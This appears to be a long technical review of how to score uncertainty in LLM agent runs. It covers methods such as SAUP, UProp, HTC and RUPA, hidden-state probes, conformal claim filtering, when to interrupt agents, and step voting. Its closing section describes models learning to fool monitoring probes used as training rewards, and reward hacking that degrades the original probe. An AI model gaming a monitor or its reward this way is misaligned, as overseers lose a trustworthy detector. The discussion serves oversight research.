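Hathidara found a similar effect in three environments, including ALFWorld. The step number and the length of the agent's output together predicted the outcome with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86, while the stated confidence of an untrained Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.46 to 0.58. But the step number can't help someone choose between two runs at step 10. Hathidara tests whether a score can by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task and step.

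## Which scores predict that a whole run will fail?

No score has yet predicted failed runs reliably across models and tasks. In the broadest comparison so far, some token-probability scores indicated lower risk for failed runs than for successful ones, and simply counting an agent's turns worked about as well as more elaborate methods. Repeating the whole run and checking whether the outcomes agree did slightly better on average, but it takes several times as much computation. Classifiers trained on finished runs can do better on tasks similar to their training tasks, though they may flag a failure only after the run is over.

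### Fixed rules for combining steps

Oh and colleagues define the uncertainty of a run as a sum over its turns, and they show how the simpler rules relate to that sum. If $U_i \ge 0$ is the uncertainty of the agent's action at turn $i$, and the weights $w_i$ are not negative and add up to 1, then

$$\sum_i U_i \;\ge\; \max_i U_i \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i U_i.$$

The middle term is the rule that uses only the least certain turn. In the right-hand term, equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the first or last turn gives the first-turn or last-turn rule. Every rule is therefore a lower bound on the full sum. But a lower bound doesn't have to rank runs in the same order as the sum, and two rules can easily order them differently.

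We can compare two runs. In the first, whose five step probabilities were given earlier, the agent requested Halden Pumps' accounts for the wrong year. In the second, an invented run that succeeded, the agent hesitated a little over its wording throughout.

| Run | Step probabilities | Mean | Lowest | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed (wrong year) | 0.45, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
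| Successful (hesitant wording) | 0.90, 0.60, 0.85, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The mean score and the last step's score make the failed run look safer than the other run, while the lowest score and the first step's score rank the two runs correctly. If the doubtful request had come at the second step, the first step's score would have ranked them incorrectly too.

Oh and colleagues averaged token entropy and the agent's stated confidence over all turns on τ²-bench. Token entropy had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66 and stated confidence between 0.52 and 0.69, so neither was much better than the negative log probabilities described earlier.

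### Weighting steps by their situation

Qiwei Zhao and co-workers introduced SAUP in 2025 to replace fixed weights with weights that depend on the agent's situation. As Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, summarize the method, it multiplies the uncertainty $U_n$ of each step by a weight $W_n$ and takes the root mean square over all $N$ steps:

$$U_{\text{run}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (W_n U_n)^2}$$

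Squaring makes a single very uncertain step count for more. If $U_n$ is the negative natural logarithm of the step probability and all weights are 1, the failed run above scores 0.36 and the successful one 0.27, so the failed run correctly gets the higher score. The plain average of the same values ranks them in the wrong order, with 0.18 for the failed run and 0.23 for the successful one.

The weights can undo this. If they rise evenly from 0.2 at the first step to 1 at the last, on the theory that later steps matter more, the failed run scores 0.08 and the successful one 0.15. More informative weights might depend on the content of the steps, for example by increasing when the run has drifted from the original question or when a tool's result doesn't fit the request. In the Halden Pumps run, the database returned what the agent had asked for, so even this scheme might not have given extra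 weight to the request for the wrong year.

Another version of SAUP learns the weights with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of unobserved states that change over time. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) object in *UProp* that this requires labelled examples from the same kind of task.

### Inheriting doubt from earlier decisions

UProp, the method that Duan and colleagues propose instead, starts from the fact that a step can look certain only because an earlier choice has settled it. Let $y_t$ be the decision at step $t$ and $x$ the task. The total entropy of the decision has two parts:

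$$H(y_t \mid x) = \underbrace{H(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)}_{\text{doubt about this decision}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t; y_i \mid y_{i+1}, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)}_{\text{doubt inherited from earlier ones}}$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing an earlier decision reduces the uncertainty about the current one. Suppose the agent requests the accounts for 2023 with probability 0.45 and for 2024 with probability 0.55, then copies whatever revenue the database returns. Before it chooses the year, there are 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the revenue it will write. Almost no uncertainty remains once it has chosen, so $I$ is about 0.99 bits, and the uncertainty about the revenue is inherited from the choice of year.

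Computing the second part exactly would require exploring every path the agent might have taken, so UProp estimates it from samples:

1. At each step, sample ten possible decisions and carry out one of them.
2. Continue in this way until the run ends, and repeat the whole process ten times.
3. Estimate the doubt about each decision from the probabilities of its ten samples.
4. Estimate the doubt it inherits from an earlier step by comparing that step's ten samples with the decision carried out there. The more they differ, the more doubt passes on.
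5. Add up both parts over the run, and correct for the number of steps.

The correction in the last step changes what the score means. If $a_t$ is the doubt about decision $t$ itself and $b_t$ the doubt it inherits, the corrected score is

$$\frac{\sum_t (a_t + b_t)}{\sum_t (1 + b_t/a_t)} = \frac{\sum_t \sigma_t a_t}{\sum_t \sigma_t}, \qquad \sigma_t = 1 + \frac{b_t}{a_t}.$$

This score is again a weighted average of each decision's own doubt. It gives the most weight to steps that inherit much doubt but have little of their own, which pulls the average down. Suppose the choice of year has 0.99 bits of its own doubt, and the revenue figure has 0.05 bits of its own and 0.99 inherited. The score is then only 0.09, while the plain average of the two steps' own doubt is 0.52. The correction can therefore hide the inherited doubt in the case that motivates the method.

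The printed estimate of inherited doubt also contains a constant that, with ten samples, adds about 6.9 for each earlier step even if all the samples are identical. Duan and colleagues say that a unanimous step should pass on no doubt. Unless their software removes the constant, inherited doubt grows automatically with the number of steps. This may partly explain why it dominated after the first few steps in their experiments.

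UProp still did somewhat better than simpler scores from the same samples. Its average AUROC over five models was 0.77 on tasks in a Linux system, compared with 0.75 for the best baseline, averaged predictive entropy. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several facts, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. Entropy was slightly better than UProp in two of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. The default settings require about 3,000 sampled decisions for a run of 30 steps, which is a lot of computation for a gain of 0.02 to 0.04.

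### Learning from the whole probability trace

Rather than choose a rule in advance, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fit one to labelled runs. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), reduces all the token probabilities in a run to 48 numbers:

| Kind of feature | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change between steps | 19 | The change in average token confidence from the first step to the last |
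| First and last step | 14 | How evenly confidence is spread over the tokens of the last step |
| Stability | 10 | How much token confidence varies within a step, on average |
| Structure | 5 | The number of steps, or the average number of tokens per step |

A logistic model turns the list of features $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability that the run succeeded:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

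The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ are learned from at most 500 labelled runs per benchmark. A larger model could memorize so few examples, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that sets many of the weights to zero. This version kept between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark.

The tests of HTC covered eight benchmarks, most of them collections of questions that an agent answered using code and web search. The table gives AUROCs, with expected calibration errors in brackets, for short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE). The first two scores are averages of token confidence after temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence.

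| Score | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.70 (0.07) | 0.61 (0.14) | 0.63 (0.44) |
| All steps | 0.69 (0.08) | 0.64 (0.14) | 0.57 (0.43) |
| HTC, fewer features | 0.75 (0.07) | 0.71 (0.10) | 0.64 (0.03) |

HTC ranked runs a little better each time. Its low calibration error on HLE is its most striking result but the least meaningful, because only about one run in ten seems to have succeeded there, so a constant prediction of 0.1 would also have been almost perfectly calibrated. Temperature scaling can't produce such a prediction, because it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it.

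In a test on 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, no group of features was enough by itself to predict failure. All 48 features together had an AUROC of 0.84, and the five structural features alone had 0.78. Pooling benchmarks of very different difficulty raises both figures. Within single benchmarks, the best AUROCs were between 0.64 and 0.82.

HTC's ranking often carried over to new tasks even when its calibration did not. A classifier trained on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, ranked HLE runs as well as one trained on HLE (both had an AUROC of 0.64), but its calibration error was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for the one trained on HLE. Training on seven benchmarks together helped with calibration. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the resulting classifier had a calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for one trained on GAIA itself. The classifier trained on GAIA still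 ranked the runs better, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.65, although GAIA provided only 165 runs. Anyone who moves HTC to a new task should therefore expect to recalibrate it on examples from that task.

### Following links between distant steps

HTC measures how confidence changes over a run, but it has no record of which steps depend on which. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, add this information with RUPA, which turns a run into a graph. Each message, action and tool result is a point, and links connect the current step to earlier ones. There are seven kinds of link:

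- to the step immediately before
- to the latest instruction or tool result
- to a similar earlier action
- to a step that the current one continues
- to an alternative approach to the same problem
- to a tool result that signals a failure
- to the original goal

A link from step $i$ to step $t$ has a weight $w_{it}$ that depends on the kind of link, its strength and its age. If $P_i$ is the doubt stored at step $i$, and $Q_{it}$ measures how far the current step has strayed from the goal, the doubt that arrives through the graph is essentially a weighted average:

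$$G_t = \frac{\sum_i w_{it}\,(P_i + Q_{it})}{\sum_i w_{it}}$$

RUPA mixes $G_t$ with a fading average of all earlier doubt to get $H_t$, and then adds the uncertainty $U_t$ of the current step:

$$R_t = \lambda_u U_t + \lambda_h H_t$$

The result is stored and passed on to later steps. In the Halden Pumps run, suppose the revenue note from step 7 has a doubt of 0.5 because the request before it was uncertain. Step 21, which compares revenues, is linked to that note with weight 0.6 and to a harmless step, which has a doubt of 0.1, with weight 0.4. The doubt arriving at step 21 is then 0.34. If step 21's own uncertainty is 0.02, both $\lambda$ are 0.5 and the fading average is left out, the step scores 0.18 instead of 0.02.

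This works only if the software finds the link. It looks for similar wording and certain cues, and none of the seven kinds of link specifically records that one step copied a figure from another. Unlike the methods above, RUPA assigns uncertainty to tool results, but it does so based on failed calls, empty answers and contradictions, so accurate accounts for the wrong year would seem reliable.

Ma and colleagues tested RUPA with six open-weight models of 26 to 230 billion parameters on τ²-bench (customer service), Terminal-Bench-2 (command-line work) and GAIA. Tracer is another recent method for whole runs. These are the average AUROCs over the three benchmarks for three of the models.

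| Score | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| UProp | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| SAUP | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Tracer | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| RUPA | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

RUPA had the highest average for each model. For MiniMax-M2.7, its average was 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the next best method. UProp was hardly better than the product of token probabilities, which needs no sampling.

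The results for that simple product also vary a lot with the details of the setup. In a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-27B, its AUROC was 0.21 on the airline tasks of τ²-bench and 0.30 on the retail tasks. These results are much worse than guessing, although Ma and colleagues call them close to it. Reversing the score would have given 0.79 and 0.70. In their main experiment, the same kind of score had an AUROC of 0.55 with the same model and benchmark.

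### An independent comparison

Bouchard and Chauhan compared the main families of scores without favoring one in advance. They ran five models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-4o mini) on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL and the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, 478 tasks in all. For each task, they recorded one main run without random sampling and three with it, and tested how well each score predicted whether the main run would succeed.

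The token-probability scores cover only the words of each action, not the reasoning before it. With Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the product of an action's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over all turns, but only 0.228 when taken from the first turn. Scoring a run by its least certain turn, using length-normalized probabilities, worked well for GPT-4o mini on retail tasks (AUROC 0.72) but failed on telecom tasks (0.24).

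Of the 240 token-probability results, 91 were below 0.5. Only 21 had intervals entirely below 0.5, so chance explains many of the 91, but 21 is still far more than chance would produce. Fifteen of those 21 were on telecom tasks.

Repetition is a plausible cause. An agent stuck in a loop keeps writing the same request, and a model gives high probabilities to text it has just written. Ma and colleagues found that the most suspicious step in a failed run was usually very similar to earlier steps. Averaging over turns then gives the looping run a high confidence score. This would fit the results on the airline tasks, where failed runs were longer for every model and the length-normalized average had AUROCs between 0.17 and 0.52.

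Bouchard and Chauhan summarize each family by taking its best score for each combination of model and dataset and averaging the AUROCs:

| Family | Average AUROC | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | None |
| Self-assessment by the agent's model | 0.69 | One call |
| Agreement on the actions taken | 0.71 | Three more runs |
| Agreement on the final message | 0.60 | Three more runs |
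| Agreement on the outcome, judged by another model | 0.69 | Three more runs and three short calls |

These averages are too favourable because they choose the best score after seeing the results, which helps a family with many candidates most. A user has to choose one score beforehand. Averages for single scores over the fifteen combinations on τ²-bench give a more realistic picture:

| Score | Average AUROC |
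|---|---|
| SAUP-style weighting, best version | 0.43 |
| Token probabilities, best fixed rule | 0.53 |
| Self-assessment with P(True) | 0.59 |
| Agreement on which tools to use | 0.64 |
| Number of turns, with more turns counted as riskier | 0.66 |
| Agreement on the outcome | 0.68 |

Counting turns takes virtually no compute, and it predicted failure better than self-assessment and every token-probability rule. Only agreement on the outcome had a higher average, and its lead of 0.02 is too small to mean much. Bouchard and Chauhan did not test whether adding the other scores improves predictions based on the number of turns.

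Self-assessment did much better on BFCL, where P(True) had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for all five models, than on airline tasks, where it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. The two strongest models on the airline tasks both succeeded on 74% of them, yet P(True) had an AUROC of 0.66 for MiniMax-M3 and 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B, so a capable agent can still be bad at judging its own runs.

Agreement between runs has a different weakness, because agents often fail in the same way each time. A second model judged that the outcome was the same in 95% of pairs of successful runs, 40% of pairs of failed runs, and 22% of pairs with one success and one failure. When almost every run fails, agreement becomes a poor sign of success. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, and agreement on the outcome had an AUROC of 0.34 for those tasks. On average, more runs help, raising the AUROC from 0.63 for one extra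 run to 0.68 for three.

The SAUP-style results in the table are weak evidence about SAUP itself, because Bouchard and Chauhan tested adaptations of it, which they present as controls. The original method takes separate records of the agent's thoughts, actions and observations as input, and its learned version also requires labels for the agent's situation. Bouchard and Chauhan had neither the labels nor a separate record of the thoughts. Weighting the steps differently raised the average AUROC by less than 0.01 over weighting them equally. The step probabilities were often misleading, and no set of positive weights is likely to correct that. SAUP did improve on token entropy in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, where token entropy was at least somewhat informative.

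The uncertainty is large throughout. The typical 95% interval extends 0.10 in either direction, or 0.17 where there were fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. The highest AUROC for agreement on the outcome, 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, comes from 50 runs, 13 of which failed, and has an interval from 0.73 to 0.98. On airline tasks, the best agreement score outperforms the best self-assessment for all five models, but the gap is clearly above zero only for Qwen3.5-9B.

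### Hidden states over a whole run

Probes on hidden states, which can detect some wrong tool calls, can also score whole runs. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested two ways of doing this on programming tasks. The first, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how far and how steadily the hidden states move between steps, and gives a logistic model 28 such features. The second, the Action Representation Probe, works as follows:

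1. Take the final-layer hidden state at the last token of every action, such as a database query. Leave out the command that submits the answer, so that the probe can't rely on how the run ended.
2. Average these vectors over the run.
3. Compress the average to the 64 numbers that capture most of the variation between runs.
4. Fit a logistic model that predicts success, and calibrate its output.

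Software tests determined whether each run succeeded, which avoids the errors of a judging model. The table gives AUROCs for three open-weight models on 200 Bash command-line tasks, 1,014 SQL database questions and 971 Python problems.

| Model and task | Mean token probability | HTC | Movement of hidden states | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
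| Qwen 14B, SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

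The action probe beat HTC in eight of the nine settings. The exception, DeepSeek on Bash, could be chance because only about 45 of its runs succeeded. Measuring the movement of hidden states beat HTC in only five settings. HTC beat the mean token probability in every setting. This supports using the whole trace, and the evidence comes from outside the group that proposed the idea.

A probe has an advantage over HTC because the hidden state at an action also reflects what the agent has read, such as an error message from the previous query. The hidden state may also reflect the subject of the task. The SQL questions share databases, and the training and test sets apparently were not separated by database. The probe could therefore have learned which databases are difficult, much as a probe on tool calls might learn that Java tasks are difficult. Testing the probe on databases absent from the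 training data would show whether this happened.

Mammen and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters and limited each run to ten turns. Over hundreds of turns, averaging would dilute the hidden state of a single bad decision just as it dilutes a low token probability. They also did not compare the probe with the strongest scores in Bouchard and Chauhan's comparison, which were the number of turns, self-assessment and agreement between runs.

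### Scores that come too late

Most of these results are about judging whether a finished run succeeded. Someone who wants to stop a failing agent needs to know while the agent is still running. The typical failed coding run described earlier became unrecoverable less than halfway through.

A score designed for finished runs can't simply be applied to an unfinished one, because some of its inputs don't exist yet. HTC's features include the confidence of the last step, the number of steps and the change from start to finish. Across its benchmarks, the most important feature came more often from the group describing the first or last step than from any other group. Halfway through a run, the software would have to use the current step in place of the last one, but agents usually do different things in the middle of a job than at the end.

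The number of turns can be misleading when predicting failure partway through a run. With Qwen2.5-7B on airline tasks, successful runs averaged 13 turns and failed runs averaged 21. A classifier trained on finished runs will learn that short runs tend to succeed. At turn 8, every run is still short, so the classifier will rate them all as safe, including those that later fail.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible prediction cannot get worse, on average, as more of a run becomes available. Early warnings will therefore tend to be less accurate than predictions made at the end of a run, but the proof does not quantify the difference. They suggest training versions of HTC on partial runs but did not test any. The action probe takes less than 0.05 milliseconds and could in principle run after every action, but Mammen and colleagues trained and tested it only on averages over complete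 runs.

Ma and colleagues tested partial runs and report that RUPA identified likely failures earlier than the other methods. To be useful, the warning also has to come while the agent can still recover.

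## What can be done with the scores?

For now, the best use of uncertainty scores is to choose which claims or actions are worth the effort of checking. Deleting everything with a bad score removes too much correct work, because true claims usually far outnumber false ones. During an agent's run, a check is worthwhile only if it can still change the outcome. Scores can also serve as rewards in training, but the model may then learn to get better scores without making fewer errors.

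### Base rates

Suppose that the report on Halden Pumps has 200 claims and only 10 are false. A detector with 70% recall and 10% false alarms, roughly the level of the best probes on long answers, flags 7 of the false claims and 19 of the 190 true ones. Only 27% of its 26 flags are right, and 3 false claims pass. If $\pi$ is the share of false claims, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

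$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If there were 60 false claims instead of 10, three in four of the same detector's flags would be correct. Its flags therefore become less reliable as the writing model improves and makes fewer false claims, even if the detector's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged claims:

| Action | False claims left | True claims lost |
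|---|---|---|
| Delete the 26 flagged claims | 3 | 19 |
| Check the 26 flagged claims and correct the false ones | 3 | 0 |
| Check 26 claims at random and correct the false ones | About 9 | 0 |

If each check takes five minutes, checking the flagged claims takes a little over two hours, or 19 minutes per error found. Checking the whole report takes almost 17 hours, or 100 minutes per error. A detector whose flags are mostly wrong can therefore still save a reader most of the work. The figures in the table are for a checker that makes no mistakes. An automatic checker that wrongly rejects 16% of true claims, as the labelling model used by Obeso and colleagues did in their audit, would reject about 3 of the 19 true claims that were flagged.

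Which claims are worth checking depends on how bad an error would be. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as doing a check, a claim is worth checking when its chance of being false is above 5%. Flagged claims have a 27% chance of being false and unflagged ones 1.7%, so only the flagged ones are worth checking. But if missing an error in a debt figure would be 100 times as bad as doing a check, the threshold for that figure falls to 1%, and it is worth checking even if the detector doesn't flag it.

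### Stopping an answer

A probe that runs while the model writes can also stop the answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. When any token's score passed a threshold, the software halted the model and replaced its answer with a statement such as "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

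The same rule would be useless for a long report because one false alarm would stop it, so long outputs need a separate response to each claim. Even if all 200 claims in a report were true, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of true claims would almost certainly halt it. To let half of such reports through, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.35% of true claims, assuming false alarms are independent.

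### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a method that removes doubtful claims until the rest of the answer is entirely correct with a chosen probability. It applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past examples to set an error rate for new ones. The user picks the acceptable error rate $\alpha$, and the method then works as follows:

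1. Collect $n$ answers, split them into claims, and have people label every claim. Give each claim a confidence score, such as the share of resampled answers that contain it.
2. For each answer, find the lowest safe cutoff. At this cutoff and every higher one, all the claims that remain are true.
3. Sort the $n$ safe cutoffs and take number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest.
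4. In new answers, remove every claim with a score below this value and merge the rest into a text.

Suppose an answer has true claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and false ones with 0.6 and 0.2. A safe cutoff must be just above 0.6, so the true claim at 0.4 disappears as well. Now suppose there are nine labelled answers and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The method uses the eighth-lowest safe cutoff. If a new answer comes from the same source as the nine, its own safe cutoff is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, and in eight of them the chosen cutoff is high enough. In general,

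$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P(\text{all remaining claims are true}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The lower limit holds even when the scores are poor, but the method then has to remove more claims, and an empty answer counts as correct. A claim counts as true if the annotators accepted it.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. On biographies, the share of entirely correct answers rose from about 25% to 80%, but the method removed about half the claims. On search-engine questions and mathematics problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points from around 75%, with a quarter of the claims removed for the questions and a tenth for the problems. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 described four people of that name, and the filtered answer kept only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes.

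The guarantee holds on average over all prompts. If half the reports are about famous companies and half about obscure ones, an overall rate of 80% could mean 95% for the famous companies and 65% for the obscure ones. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers. With only 25 labelled answers per set, the actual rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across sets.

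Long reports are harder because the safe cutoff depends on the highest-scoring false claim. If the scores of false claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a 90% chance of removing every false claim requires a cutoff of 0.90 when the report contains one and 0.99 when it contains ten. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen share of the remaining claims is true. It seems better suited to long reports, although it brought only small gains in their tests.

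### Claims that depend on each other

The guarantee doesn't require the claims within an answer to be independent, because each answer counts as one example. But when claims depend on each other, the filter can remove one and keep another that rests on it. For example, it might delete the incorrect revenue figure for Halden Pumps and keep the revenue per employee calculated from it.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, addressed this with a stricter standard, under which each claim must follow from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. For each possible cutoff, the software removes the claims that are too doubtful and then any claims that depend on them. The conformal method then chooses among the resulting versions.

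On mathematics problems, 90% of the filtered outputs met the stricter standard, and they kept close to 80% of the original claims. The original method, which ignores dependencies, did not reach its target rates under this standard. But the reasoning in an output can be correct without reaching a final answer. At a 10% error rate, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the original method.

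The graphs are a weak point for long reports. GPT-4o had trouble building them for outputs with many claims, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical because most biographical facts don't follow from one another. A company report contains both standalone facts and claims that follow from other claims, so it would probably need a graph only for its calculations and conclusions.

Agent steps create further problems. Conformal prediction assumes that new examples are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The steps of one run don't meet this assumption, because each step depends on the earlier ones. Whole runs can meet it if the tasks, tools and model stay the same. However, a filter that changes what the agent reads during a run also changes the later steps, so labelled runs collected without the filter are no longer a fair sample. Software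 also can't take back an email the agent has already sent the way it can delete a sentence from a draft.

### When to interrupt an agent

The run most likely to fail isn't always the one most worth interrupting. Lin and colleagues therefore separate the risk of failure from what they call the intervention advantage, which concerns whether acting now would change the outcome. In a simple form, let $q_0$ be the chance of success if the agent continues alone, $q_1$ the chance after an intervention, $V$ the value of success and $c$ the cost of intervening. Intervening is worthwhile if

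$$(q_1 - q_0)\,V > c.$$

Here are two invented runs:

| Situation | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has built a website in the wrong folder and has almost no steps left | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| The agent doesn't know which year's accounts the client wants | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

A risk score would send a reviewer to the first run, but the same effort does much more good in the second.

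Mistakes also do more harm when the agent can't reverse them. Suppose that asking the user takes one minute and always prevents the error. If opening the wrong file wastes half a minute, even a 10% chance of error wastes only 0.05 minutes on average, so asking isn't worthwhile. If a wrong email takes five hours to put right, a 1% chance of error wastes three minutes on average, so the agent should ask first. For the email, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above 0.33%. No score described so far is calibrated well enough to tell 0.2% from 0.5%, so always requiring approval for certain actions is more sensible than using a threshold.

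### Rechecking and retrying

Prasad and colleagues tested intervening partway through a long answer. When their probes flagged a claim by Gemma-3-12B, the software asked the model in a separate context to keep, retract or correct it. The software then used further probes to help choose the best of 32 responses and inserted it into the answer, and the model continued from there. They also trained the model to write better corrections.

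The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model's lower error rate before any correction, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The other 35 points came from fewer errors in the text after the corrections. Greater caution may explain part of this, but the number of claims per answer fell only from about 64 to 59, too little to explain most of the effect. Without training, the same procedure reduced false claims by about 31%.

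Only about a third of all false claims ended in a proper correction or retraction, because the probes caught 56% of them and the model handled 42% of the caught ones badly. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the rest of the answer degenerate. About 85% of the flags were right, but the prompts were designed to provoke errors, so this share would be lower in a report with few false claims. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, had also labelled the probes' training data.

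A retry can fail if the wrong attempt stays in the context, as the experiments with wrong drafts showed. Removing the doubtful parts first seems to help. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT their filtered solutions and asked it to fill in the gaps. With the strictest filter, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%. When the filter ignored dependencies between claims, the rate fell only to 26%, perhaps because the model had to build on steps whose supporting claims were missing. With looser filters, the difference was smaller, with an error rate of 14% when the filter accounted for dependencies and 19% when it didn't.

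### Voting on every step

If each step takes little compute and can be repeated, a system can check every step instead of choosing which ones to check. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure.

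The MAKER system made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. It solved the whole puzzle without an error.

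If a single response is correct with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of $k$ votes picks the correct answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.999$, the chance of getting all the moves right is:

| Required lead | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs few extra votes per step.

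Voting works only if errors are mostly independent. In two test runs on 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, and without the rules for discarding responses, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than chance would predict. Even length was a useful warning sign, since responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

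Voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6, voting until one answer leads by three votes lowers the chance of choosing the correct answer from 40% to 23%. Voting therefore misses the same consistent errors as resampling.

The puzzle also had advantages that most work lacks. The prompt contained a complete strategy, every step was of the same kind, and a short description of the position gave the model everything else it needed. Votes counted as equal only if they matched exactly, which works for disk moves but not for paragraphs. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance because they knew the correct moves. In a company report, voting would work for small operations such as choosing the year for a database request or copying a figure. An agent can also compare three drafts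 of an email, but it has to do this before sending one, because a sent email can't be taken back.

### Scores as training rewards

A probe's score can also serve as a reward during training, which is much cheaper than checking every output. Prasad and colleagues estimated that their probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $344,000 for Gemini with web search. However, the model may learn to get good scores from the probe without becoming more accurate, which would also ruin the probe as a detector.

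Prasad and colleagues rewarded good corrections and retractions, not low scores on the original claims. The probes scored the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed each correction, so the model in training could raise its reward only by writing different text. After training, choosing among corrections with the trained model's own hidden states gave almost the same success rates as with the frozen copy's, though this test covered only one training run. The trained model made as many claims as before, but that count doesn't show whether it had replaced obscure but true details with safer ones, which a probe that flags obscure details as doubtful could encourage.

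Other experiments used probes for toxicity, harmfulness or dishonesty, so they are only indirect evidence about factual errors. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of using a probe's score to train a one-billion-parameter model. In the first, they used the score to choose which of several answers the model should learn to prefer, and the probe's AUROC after training was 0.98. In the second, they added the score directly to the training penalty, and the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 after the same training without the penalty. They ran each version only once, so these small differences could be noise.

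*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains why it matters how training uses a probe's score. A reward changes which texts the model writes. If training can also trace the score back through the probe, it can change the hidden states so that the same text gets a better score. In experiments with models of up to 32 billion parameters, the original probe stayed largely reliable when training could not use this second route. When training could use it to reduce reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn its reward, the cheating decreased but the original probe became much worse. A new linear probe, trained on the changed model, could detect the cheating again.

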